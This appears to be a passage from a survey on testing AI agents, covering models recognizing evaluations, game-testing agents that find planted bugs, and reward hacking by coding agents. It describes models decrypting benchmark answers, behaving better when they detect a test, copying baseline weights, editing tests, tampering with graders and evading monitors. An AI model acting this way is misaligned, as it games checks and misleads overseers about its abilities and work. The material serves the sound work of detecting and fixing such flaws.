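A model's awareness that it is being tested can also spoil a test of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web research benchmark and decrypted the answers instead of finding them on the web.

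The evidence on how a model's awareness of being tested affects safety tests is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discussed experiments that changed this awareness directly. Reducing it led to more covert harmful behavior, and increasing it led to less. These results suggest that a model that recognizes a test will look safer than it is.

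*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment, which used a task built to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have a flawed grader. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

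In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in real use. They found a gap in the other direction, with all six making the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong aim made them substantially worse.

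An agent that reaches a warning halfway through moving some files may carry on if it thinks it is being tested for persistence, or stop if it thinks it is being tested for caution. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned agents' behavior, so it may have worked as a hint about the test's aim. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested the explanation. Until someone does, evaluators cannot correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use than in a test.

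### Whether realistic settings help

One reply is to make tests more realistic, so that a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen found that their models behaved differently in tests than in comparable real use, which gives some support for testing in realistic conditions. But this does not show that a more realistic test would make a model less aware of being tested.

The early shops were only partly realistic. Claudius's instructions described its Slack messages as email, and it discovered the discrepancy. Andon Labs admits that the shops are somewhat less realistic because customers try to fool its agents several times a day. It considered this a good tradeoff in 2025, but said it might move to calmer settings if models became aware of their unusual situation.

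A physical store gives an agent fewer such clues, but it involves people who never agreed to a test. Mona applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. Willison considers such experiments unethical and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders.

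Evaluators need not lose much information by using that safeguard. One of Andon Labs' vending agents, working for a business that sold snacks, tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms. A human reviewer blocked the email, but Andon Labs still learned what the agent had tried to do. The company missed only what would have happened if the email had been sent. Developers can also avoid involving outsiders by building tests from records of real use.

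A realistic trial can still miss faults. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was about as realistic as a trial can be, since ordinary users were asking their own questions. The test missed the model's sycophancy because OpenAI measured whether users liked the answers.

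## Experiments with exploring agents in games with planted bugs

Players and customers try only a small part of what a game or an AI agent can do, so studios also use programs that play the game. A studio can run hundreds of these programs at once and rerun them after every change. Testers may have to repeat their checks of a large map hundreds of times during development because designers change it so often, according to *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022).

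EA, which put the manual testing of *Battlefield V* at half a million hours, already uses scripted bots for some of its testing. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's system, AutoPlayers. A tester gives a bot an objective, such as defending a point or following another player, and the system works out the movements. The bot usually follows a route across the navigation mesh, a prepared map of the surfaces characters can walk on.

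These bots are predictable and repeat a known task well, but they go only where the navigation mesh allows. Suppose a wall looks solid but lacks its collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops characters from passing through it. If the navigation mesh goes around the wall, the bot will too, and it will never find the bug.

### A wall that agents could walk through

In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at EA removed the collision mesh from one wall of a small test level. In a second version, they added five places where a character would get stuck. Researchers plant faults like these so that they can measure how many a search method finds.

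The researchers compared a scripted bot with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. The learning agents had no navigation mesh and used the same controls as a player. They gained reward for each step towards a goal and lost the same amount for each step away.

Early in training, the agents wandered all over the level. By the end, they were taking a shortcut to the goals through the faulty wall, while the scripted bot kept to its usual route. In the second version, the researchers mapped where each agent was when its time ran out, and the map showed all five places where agents got stuck.

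The agents learned to use the gap because it brought them closer to a reward. A fully trained agent would have had no reason to go near the same gap in a wall far from any goal. Lu and colleagues criticize the method for discouraging agents from exploring the rest of the map. The attraction to shortcuts is useful here, though it also leads agents to exploit flawed tasks. The results are heat maps, not detection rates, and the people reading the maps knew where the faults were.

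The agents' other advantage is speed. With one training server and four other computers, they performed about 30,000 actions a second, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 people playing at once.

### Rewarding agents for reaching new places

*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment that dropped the goals and rewarded agents only for visiting places that few agents had visited. Researchers call this kind of reward curiosity. The map was 500 meters square and 50 meters high, with climbable walls, elevators and platforms that a character could reach only by a series of jumps.

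The method works as follows:

1. A central server keeps a list of visited points, each with a counter *N*. The list starts empty.
2. When an agent reports its position, the server finds the nearest point on the list. If that point is more than 5 meters away, the server adds the new position with *N* = 1. Otherwise it adds 1 to the nearest point's counter.
3. The agent receives the reward *R* = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500).
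4. After 3,000 steps, equivalent to a minute of play, the agent restarts from a point on the list. The chance of choosing a point is proportional to 1/*N*, and the server skips points where the character was in mid-air.

The first visit to a point earns 0.5 × (1 − 1/500), or 0.499. The 250th earns 0.25, and the 500th earns nothing. The counter goes up with every report, so an agent also uses up a point's reward by standing still there. At 50 steps a second, with a report at every step, that would take ten seconds. Restarts are also more likely at less-visited points, and a point with 10 visits is 40 times as likely to be chosen as one with 400.

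The 5-meter distance is a compromise. A shorter distance would give the server too many points to track, and a longer one would make rewards so rare that the agents would struggle to learn. But once a point is on the list, no other point within 5 meters of it counts as new, so an agent gets no extra reward for examining every corner nearby.

The researchers ran 320 agents, which shared the list and a single neural network. They estimated that a character could visit about 25,000 points, and the agents visited 90 percent of them in around 24 hours. This percentage is the coverage, the share of a system's reachable states or features that testing has visited. Agents that moved at random but restarted the same way reached only the easily accessible areas.

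### Boundary lines as an oracle

Visiting a place does not show whether a character should be able to get there, so Gordillo and colleagues let designers draw a boundary around the playable area. When an agent crosses it, the run ends, and the tool saves the agent's path unless it has already saved one that crosses at a similar place. Designers can also mark regions inside the map that players should not be able to enter. The researchers marked two, and the agents got into one.

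The server keeps two more records, which designers can use to find bugs that don't involve a boundary. It counts how many runs end at each point, because an unusually high number suggests that characters get stuck there. It also records which points agents have moved between, so a designer can ask for a route from one place to another.

| Fault | Planted? | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall segment without a collision mesh | Yes | A path across the boundary |
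| Surfaces that freeze the character | Yes | Many runs ending in the same place |
| Gap between objects that throws the character into the sky | No | A path across the boundary |
| Slope that lets the character climb a platform without the elevator | No | A route between two chosen points |
| Gap between platforms that traps the character | No | Many runs ending in the same place |

The agents found all the planted spots where characters get stuck, but the faults nobody planted are more interesting because the test wasn't designed around them. In the strangest case, a character got wedged between two objects until the physics engine, the code that simulates forces and collisions, threw it into the sky. The tool saved the path because the character had left the playable area, and the researchers then closed the gap.

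The boundary worked well as an oracle because it did not depend on how the character got out. A designer could have drawn it without ever imagining a flying character. The slope was harder to catch because the agents that climbed it stayed inside the boundary. Someone had to look at the route and realize that players were supposed to take the elevator.

### Faults that agents find but nobody notices

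In a follow-up at EA, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, planted faults in another map about 500 meters square. They counted the faults that agents found separately from those that the software flagged, to measure how many faults agents encountered without anyone being alerted.

Agents driven only by curiosity visited 2.39 million different states, more than agents using any other method in the comparison. They found 10 of the planted faults, but the software flagged only 3. Without an example of normal play, it had little basis for deciding which paths were suspicious.

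CCPT supplies that example. People recorded six demonstrations of the intended route to each of four hard-to-reach places. The software gives each agent a number α between 0 and 1 at the start of a run. The agent's reward is α times a curiosity reward, plus (1 − α) times a reward for imitating the demonstrations, plus a bonus for reaching the destination. The higher α is, the more the agent looks for a different route instead of copying the people.

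After training, the software flags successful runs that have an α of at least 0.5 and an average curiosity reward above a threshold. These runs reached the right place by an unusual route. With this method the agents visited fewer states, 1.91 million, but they found 13 faults, and the software flagged them all. In one case, an agent had learned to get over a wall by using a glitch that allowed endless jumps.

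Using the demonstrations as the oracle limits the search. Sestini and colleagues acknowledge that agents can miss faults far from the demonstrated routes, and each area needs a separate run. An unusual route may also be legitimate. For example, the software highlighted a hidden path in a level based on the shooter *Doom* that could well have been legitimate.

Extra runs of an AI agent are likewise of limited use if nobody recognizes the unintended strategies in its transcripts.

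### Random moves from well-chosen starting points

Lu and colleagues at Microsoft Research used a simpler method that involves no learning. It is based on the Go-Explore algorithm, which saves the positions that agents reach and sends agents back to the most promising ones. From there, an agent moves at random for 128 steps before the software sends it to another saved position.

The researchers tried two rules for choosing where to restart, as well as a mixture of the two. One favors positions with few visits, as at EA. The other favors positions close to a part of the navigation mesh that no agent has reached yet.

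On a map about 100 meters square, all three versions consistently found both planted faults in about half an hour. One fault was a badly configured wall that let agents get on top of it and then fall off the edge of the map. The other was a solid block that they could enter. On a city map 1.5 kilometers square, 16 agents covered the navigation mesh in 10 hours on a single machine.

The mesh that restricts scripted bots serves here as an oracle, because it records where the designers expect characters to go. The software marks any position more than 3 meters from the mesh as unexpected. It also marks parts of the mesh that no agent reached, since something may be blocking the way. On the larger maps, agents climbed tall structures and fell off into unexpected areas. The researchers describe this as a common source of bugs, but they do not count how many of the marked places were real faults.

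The restarting rule also affected the results on the city map. The rule that headed for unreached parts of the mesh covered the mesh fastest, but it discovered far fewer distinct positions than the rule that favored places with few visits. A search guided by the designers' expectations was less likely to reach places they had not thought of.

Go-Explore did much better than random network distillation, a learned form of curiosity. In that method, one neural network produces an arbitrary but fixed output for each situation, and a second network learns to predict it. The second network makes larger errors in unfamiliar situations, so its error can serve as a reward for novelty. But as it trains on new areas, it can forget what it learned about old ones, which may then appear new again. Go-Explore avoids this problem because it keeps a list of saved positions.

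Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. When Lu and colleagues gave the learned agents the same restarts, these agents were ahead of the random ones at first but then fell behind. The researchers suggest that what the agents learned in the first areas did not help them in later ones.

EA's curiosity reward also uses an exact list of visited points, so this is not evidence against it. But the result does seem to conflict with EA's finding that random moves performed badly even with good restarts. The length of each attempt may explain the difference. EA's random agents had 3,000 steps before a restart and could easily wander back over familiar ground, while Microsoft's had only 128. The maps also differed, and neither team compared the two methods on the same map.

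Both methods need an environment that can return to an earlier state. Developers can often do this for a coding agent by restoring a copy of its files, but they cannot do it for a shop with real customers. The methods also benefit from an easy measure of novelty, the distance in meters between two positions in the game. Applying novelty search to language models requires another way to measure how different two conversations are.

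### What production use cost

EA also tried learning agents in games it was preparing for sale. Gillberg and colleagues used them for helicopters in *Battlefield 2042* and for the zero-gravity sections of *Dead Space* (2023), both of which were hard to script. The helicopters were difficult to fly at that stage, even for expert players, and the team kept changing how they handled.

The researchers did not replace the scripted bots. AutoPlayers still chose where to go, and the learned model took over the controls only when a bot entered a helicopter or a section without gravity. This made the learning problem much smaller, but several costs remained:

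- *Battlefield 2042* is a multiplayer game, so the researchers could train many agents in each copy and ran 250 on five game servers. *Dead Space* is a single-player game, and they managed only 7 agents at a time.
- When they sped up the game to train faster, the physics failed, and parked helicopters fell through the ground.
- Unfinished games are unstable, so the researchers recommend training on a separate copy of the most stable version. A model will almost certainly need retraining as the game changes.
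- The scripted system allowed less than 100 microseconds for each decision, which ruled out large models.

In *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) report similar trouble from interviews with 17 people who create agents for commercial games. One engineer's first agent collected only five samples a second but needed a couple of million, so the experiment had to run for weeks. Bugs in the unfinished games, such as attacks that didn't work, often blocked training. So an agent meant to find bugs can be least useful early in development, when there are the most bugs.

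Gillberg and colleagues conclude that adding learning agents to a scripted system is possible but difficult. Their account is good evidence about the difficulties, but it provides little evidence about the benefits because they do not report how many bugs the agents found.

### Language models as testers

A language model's training data includes a lot about how games usually work, so the model can start testing a game without being trained on that game. TITAN, the system in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN summarizes the game's state, for example by reporting a character's health as high, medium or low, and suggests about five sensible actions. If 20 actions in a row bring no progress, the model reviews what it has tried, assesses whether a bug is the cause, and makes a new plan.

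Professional testers completed all 20 tasks, and TITAN completed 95 percent of them. But the testers visited only about 34 percent of the known states on average, compared with 73 percent for TITAN, since people who know how to finish a task tend to go straight to the end.

The paper reports that TITAN detected 82 percent of the bugs and the human testers 18 percent, but these percentages match the counts for only one of the two games (9 and 2 out of 11 bugs). For the other game, one table lists three bugs found by the human testers and another lists one. The testers were new to both games and concentrated on finishing the tasks, so the comparison does not show how well they would do if they were trying to break the games.

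The bugs that the paper calls "seeded" came from six months of the developers' own bug reports, which makes them more realistic than bugs invented for an experiment. But the collection leaves out any bugs that the studio's existing methods had missed.

TITAN also found four bugs that nobody had reported. In one quest, the player had to defeat six enemies, but the game sometimes accepted five. TITAN discovered this after interrupting the fight to do something else, whereas the human testers defeated all six and saw nothing wrong. Another bug froze the game when the player used an item through an on-screen button instead of the inventory. These four bugs and the use of TITAN by testers on eight commercial projects are better evidence of its value than the percentages. Its false alarm rate was 30 percent, so someone still has to check its reports.

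*GBQA* tests language models on 30 small games containing 124 confirmed bugs. AI agents wrote the games, and the models play them through a text interface. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 60 of the bugs (48.39 percent) when it could read the design documents and source code and take 500 steps in each game. As an ordinary player without them, it found 44 (35.48 percent).

More steps helped, but with diminishing returns. With the documents, the model found 31 bugs in 50 steps and not quite twice as many in 500. The extra steps helped most with hard bugs, which a tester can notice only by comparing events far apart in the game. The model was still finding more of these as it approached the 500-step limit.

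The score probably overstates the share of all bugs that the model would find, because the benchmark includes only bugs that an AI tester had already noticed. The researchers began with 378 possible bugs that the AI tester had reported, and three professional testers confirmed 124 of them. The other 254 reports were not bugs, which suggests a serious problem with false alarms, but false alarms do not lower a model's score on the benchmark.

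Both results also come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. The *GBQA* score shows what one model could do in early 2026, and newer models may score higher.

### Looking inside the program

An agent can visit every part of a map without testing everything that can happen there. A character standing in one place might open a door, attack or drink a potion, and each action runs different code. So *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the game company Ubisoft, trained agents to reach particular functions, the named pieces of code that make up a program.

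At each step, the agent receives the call stack, a list of the functions the game is running, along with the usual information about the game. It learns which actions lead to which functions by training on recordings of people playing. A tester can then name a function and have the agent try to trigger it.

Seeing the call stack raised the best agent's success rate from 48.8 to 56.5 percent in *Crafter*, a survival game used in AI research, and from 41.2 to 47.2 percent in a robot game built with the Godot engine. These percentages measure how often the agent reached the chosen function, not how many bugs it found. A function can run many times without failing if the bug depends on an unusual combination of circumstances. If the bug is a missing collision mesh, there may be no particular function for the agent to aim at.

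Other measures of coverage count the objects in a game and the connections between them. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) describes a level with three doors and four buttons. Each door can be open or closed and each button pressed or not, which makes 14 states to check. Five connections between buttons and doors bring the total to 19. But the seven objects have 128 possible combinations of states, and an agent could complete all 19 checks without trying most of them, so high coverage by this measure would not rule out an emergent bug.

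### How much planted faults can prove

Planted faults are most useful for comparing methods, because researchers can test each method on the same map with the same faults. Researchers can also tell which faults a method never reached and which it reached but did not identify. Without planted faults, Sestini and colleagues could not have known that curious agents had run into seven faults that the software did not flag.

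Planted faults are less reliable as a measure of how many faults a method will find in general, partly because so few are planted. If a method has the same chance *q* of finding each fault, independently of the others, it has a chance of *q*^*k* of finding all *k* of them. A method that finds half of all faults would find both of two planted ones a quarter of the time. Finding five out of five is stronger evidence, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level it is compatible with a true rate as low as 55 percent. To show that the rate is above 95 percent, a researcher would need to plant 59 faults and find every one. Repeating the search on the same map, as Lu and colleagues did, shows that the method finds those particular faults reliably, but gives no evidence about other faults.

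Researchers can also plant only the kinds of fault they can think of. Most of the planted faults in the EA and Microsoft experiments stay in one place, so an agent that gets there has a good chance of triggering them, but emergent bugs may depend on what the player did an hour earlier. EA's flying character shows that an exploring agent can find something nobody planned. Researchers can't calculate a success rate from a few such discoveries, though, because nobody knows how many other faults the agents missed.

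Suppose a method finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 that nobody planted. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, those 12 are about 80 percent of the unplanted faults, and roughly 3 remain. If the unplanted faults are half as easy to find, the 12 are only 40 percent, and 18 remain. The experiment alone cannot show which estimate is closer.

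## Experiments in which learning agents exploit flawed tasks

EA's agents walked through a faulty wall because it was a shortcut to a reward. An agent can also learn to exploit faulty scoring, even if nobody is using it to find faults. Researchers saw this in games years before they saw it in coding agents.

### Three early cases in games

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in one of the company's internal benchmarks. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than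 human players. The score alone looked like skilled racing, so the researchers discovered the problem from the boat's behavior.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to a shaping reward, which gives an agent points on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each position has a value, and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. A boat that returns to its starting point loses as much as it gained, so circling earns nothing. EA's reward for steps towards a goal worked in much the same way.

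The second case involved a bug. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play eight Atari games using an evolution strategy. Each round, the method makes 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, has each copy play, and averages the best 50, giving more weight to higher scorers.

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One agent learned to jump off the edge when an enemy was beside it, because the enemy would follow. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. Another agent finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out.

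They noticed both strategies by watching the agents play, though the bug was also evident in the scores. One training run averaged 263,242 points over 30 games, while two others with the same method averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The agent triggered the bug in only 8 of the 30 games, even though it used the same network in each and only the opening moments differed. A tester who tried five games would have missed the bug about 21 percent of the time.

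The third case is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward while they were all out of sight and a penalty if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No agent received a reward for using the objects.

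After about 25 million games, the hiders began building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and after 10 million more, the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

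Box surfing is a good example of an emergent bug because it needs a ramp, a box and an oversight in how agents move. The researchers followed the agents' progress by watching them and by recording how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. Surfing appeared in those records only as a slight rise in box movement, which does not reveal what the agents were doing. Baker and colleagues warn that judging agents by watching them will become impractical as environments grow. They count surfing both as one of six stages of strategy and as a flaw that agents exploited, so it was both a fault and an interesting discovery, like the combinations in *Street Fighter II*.

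### Coding agents that skip the work

METR, a nonprofit that independently evaluates AI models, published its findings on reward hacking in June 2025. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, summarizes them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) as showing that the behavior had become increasingly evident in early and mid-2025.

In one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, the agent has to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that define the model) almost the same. The grader times the script and compares its weights with a baseline, so an agent can score well by copying the baseline weights and skipping the training. METR found reward hacking in almost 100 percent of runs, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a LessWrong post. The post uses this task because it was the most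 hackable, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents hack in general.

METR found the runs by looking for abnormally high scores and by using a language model judge and automatic classifiers. An abnormal score is a good clue in this task because real training takes time, so a script that finishes almost at once is suspicious. Scores would not have helped with the leap-year program, where editing the test earns the same full marks as repairing the code.

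A monitor can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models clues to the answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. The result is less reassuring about simple tricks, such as copying a file, which an agent may not need to reason about at length.

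Asking for honest work did not prevent hacking. MIRI gives hacking rates for several versions of a prompt. The rate was 80 percent with the original wording and 95 percent with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

### Training tasks that accept wrong fixes

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the tasks themselves. Many came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. Each task has a description of the bug, a set of tests, and a reference fix. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem.

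A patch counted as an exploit only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. A language model chose the inputs, but the programs' actual output decided the result. When the attacking model could not see any of the reference fix, this check showed that 28 of its 91 supposed exploits that passed the tests were actually the correct fix.

Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8 percent on average over three runs. Both attackers could see the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which an agent in training normally could not. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 percent. Some of the differences in behavior counted as exploits may have been harmless. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug description count, the rates with the lines visible are 8.2 percent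 for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

Rajan then looked for wrong fixes in earlier agents' runs that developers had used to train a coding agent. The developers had kept these runs because their patches passed the tests. Of 873 runs that Rajan compared with the reference fix, 19.4 percent gave a different answer on a case that the bug description covered. No person labeled these cases, but a model reviewer judged that 6.9 percent of the 873 were wrong fixes. Including a second model's verdicts puts the rate between 6.4 and 10.5 percent.

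Some wrong fixes are careless mistakes rather than attempts to cheat. In a sample from another training set, Rajan found 9 wrong fixes in 384 runs, and 7 of them were incomplete or broke something else. But training rewards a careless patch just as it would a deliberate cheat, so it can teach an agent that careless work is good enough.

Rajan also had Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks released in 2026, once showing it only what an ordinary agent would see and once also showing it the tests. An exploit counted if it failed an extra test or a repaired grader that the reference solution passed.

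| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

These figures show what the tasks permit, which may differ from what agents do when nobody asks them to cheat. So Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the DeepSWE leaderboard, leaving out tasks already repaired or excluded. Three model reviews agreed that 12 patches (0.9 percent) were wrong. These came from eight tasks on which the deliberate attack had found nothing. As in a game's public beta, extensive ordinary use exposed faults that a brief deliberate search had missed.

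### How often agents try to cheat

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) looked for attempts at cheating, including failed ones. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, and agents have 4 to 18 hours for each. Fourteen models made eight attempts at every task, for a total of 2,912 trials.

The researchers counted an exploit attempt when the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering, for example by altering the grading or trying to recover hidden answers. They did not require the agent to state its purpose, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Language models read every trial, and the researchers checked each counted case by hand. The manual checks guard against false positives but do not show how many attempts the language models missed.

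Cole and colleagues found attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the most, with 11 in 208 trials. Ten of the 38 involved copying public examples, which the researchers consider the least clear-cut kind. Only eight attempts earned any reward, and the researchers set those scores to zero. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code.

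The Accio Team, which developed the office-work agent Occamy-1.0, reported an even lower rate. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining or keeping a reward without meeting the task's objective. Ordinary mistakes do not count unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation.

The team audited transcripts in three stages:

1. Automatic detectors looked for signs such as tampering, or a high reward after very little work.
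2. A reviewer read each transcript in the context of its task, and every suspicious case received a second, independent review.
3. The team compared the most serious cases with the raw record of tool use and grading. It confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

The latest audit confirmed 4 cases of reward hacking in 4,352 transcripts, or about 0.09 percent. All four came from repeated attempts at the same task. The team concludes that, at its model's size, reward hacking comes mainly from defective tasks and grading rather than strategic deception. That may be right, but four attempts at one task are close to a single observation, and the strict standard of proof left other cases unresolved.

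The team also describes how a rare exploit can become common. Developers often select training tasks that a model solves at least occasionally. Suppose a task is impossible as written because a tool is broken, but an agent can get the answer by going around the intended interface. If it does so in 5 percent of attempts, it has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds, the task looks difficult but solvable, so the developers include it in training, which rewards the agent for the workaround.

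The Occamy and OWE-Bench rates are not directly comparable because the projects used different tasks. OWE-Bench also counted attempts that failed or that the agent later reversed, while the Accio Team set a stricter standard of proof.

Models also differed on the same tasks. In OWE-Bench, three of the fourteen models made 30 of the 38 attempts (11 by Argon, 10 by Inkling and 9 by Beam 1.0). The other eleven made 8 in 2,288 trials. Inkling and Beam 1.0 had the lowest scores on the benchmark, but Argon was in the middle, so weak ability does not fully explain the difference. The task also matters, since seven of Argon's attempts were on a single task.

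### Finding and fixing the holes before training

AI developers can test a training environment like an unfinished game level, by running an agent that tries to score well without doing the task. After they fix an exploit, they should check that it no longer works and that a legitimate solution still passes. They should then run the agent on the repaired environment again, since there may be other exploits.

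Cole and colleagues did something similar before they released OWE-Bench. They told agents to maximize their scores without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. Every later attempt to tamper with the grader failed, which suggests that the precautions worked. But the team also selected its 26 tasks from about 400 that had passed automated checks, and had no unprotected version for comparison.

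A before-and-after comparison gives stronger evidence. Rajan cites a project that repeatedly attacked and repaired graders for Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded 69.9 percent of the time before the repairs and 12.1 percent afterwards.

Repairs to flawed tasks can easily go wrong. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. An agent trained with such a test would have no honest way to earn the reward. In a trial that didn't screen out these faulty tests, a language model judged that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. With stricter checks, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

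A good repair may block more than the exploit that prompted it. Rajan ran the new DeepSWE tests on all 437 passing patches that models on the leaderboard had submitted for the eight affected tasks. The tests rejected the 12 patches already known to be wrong and 19 others, which nobody has reviewed.

SWE-bench Pro V2 shows why a repaired benchmark needs to be retested with new attacks. Its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of the original 731 tasks, yet Sonnet 5.5 could still exploit 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. Without results from the same attack on the earlier version, we can't tell how much the repairs helped.

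A search that finds no exploits still leaves some doubt. Rajan gave an exploit-seeking agent up to an hour on each of 61 science tasks, and it failed to exploit any of them. If those tasks were a random sample of similar ones, the result would still be compatible with the agent succeeding on almost 5 percent of such tasks. Rajan also tried a simpler method that needs no agent, damaging the reference answers in known ways and checking whether the grader still accepted them. This exposed loose grading in five of 40 tasks, including four that the agent had failed to exploit.

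The clearest test of the effect on training uses a different kind of grader, a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score answers. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a reward model without being detected. A second model, the Auditor, learned to recognize the Hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity.

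The researchers then trained new models to write code and measured how often they gamed the tests, as judged by GPT-4. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the results were:

| Training | Share of answers that gamed the tests | Problems solved on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
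| Original reward model, with the Auditor reducing suspicious rewards | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model, the closest equivalent to patching a game, cut how often the model gamed the tests by almost half. The Auditor cut it further, with no loss of ability. But even with the Auditor, the model gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. These are also small models, and the results may not carry over to current agents, which have far more ways to interfere with a grader.

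### Whether patches teach subtler exploits

One objection is that this practice may hide the problem. A search finds the most obvious exploits first, and if developers fix only those, training can still reward the less obvious ones. The resulting agent might cheat less often but in ways that are harder to notice.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders locked the ramps, which closed the seekers' easiest way in. After roughly another 270 million games, the seekers found a stranger way in that barely showed up in the statistics. An environment's developers may have finished training long before an agent finds an exploit that rare.

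Theory also gives reason to expect that some exploits will remain. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a score unhackable if an agent can never raise it by doing worse at the real goal. It proves that if the agent can adopt any strategy, including randomized ones, a score can be unhackable only in the trivial case where either the score or the measure of the real goal is the same whatever the agent does. The proof does not show how hard the remaining exploits are to find, and it allows useful unhackable scores when the agent has only a limited set of strategies.

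The objection applies more strongly to some fixes than to others. If developers move the grader to a separate machine, the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own copy, however well it hides the tampering. If they leave the flaw in place and penalize the agent when a monitor notices, the agent can still earn the reward by tampering undetected. Rajan cites research in which models learned to evade monitors during training. Beigi and colleagues used a monitor of this kind, called the Auditor. They trained it against a Hacker that tried to evade it, which should make it harder to fool, but they stopped updating it once the main training began.

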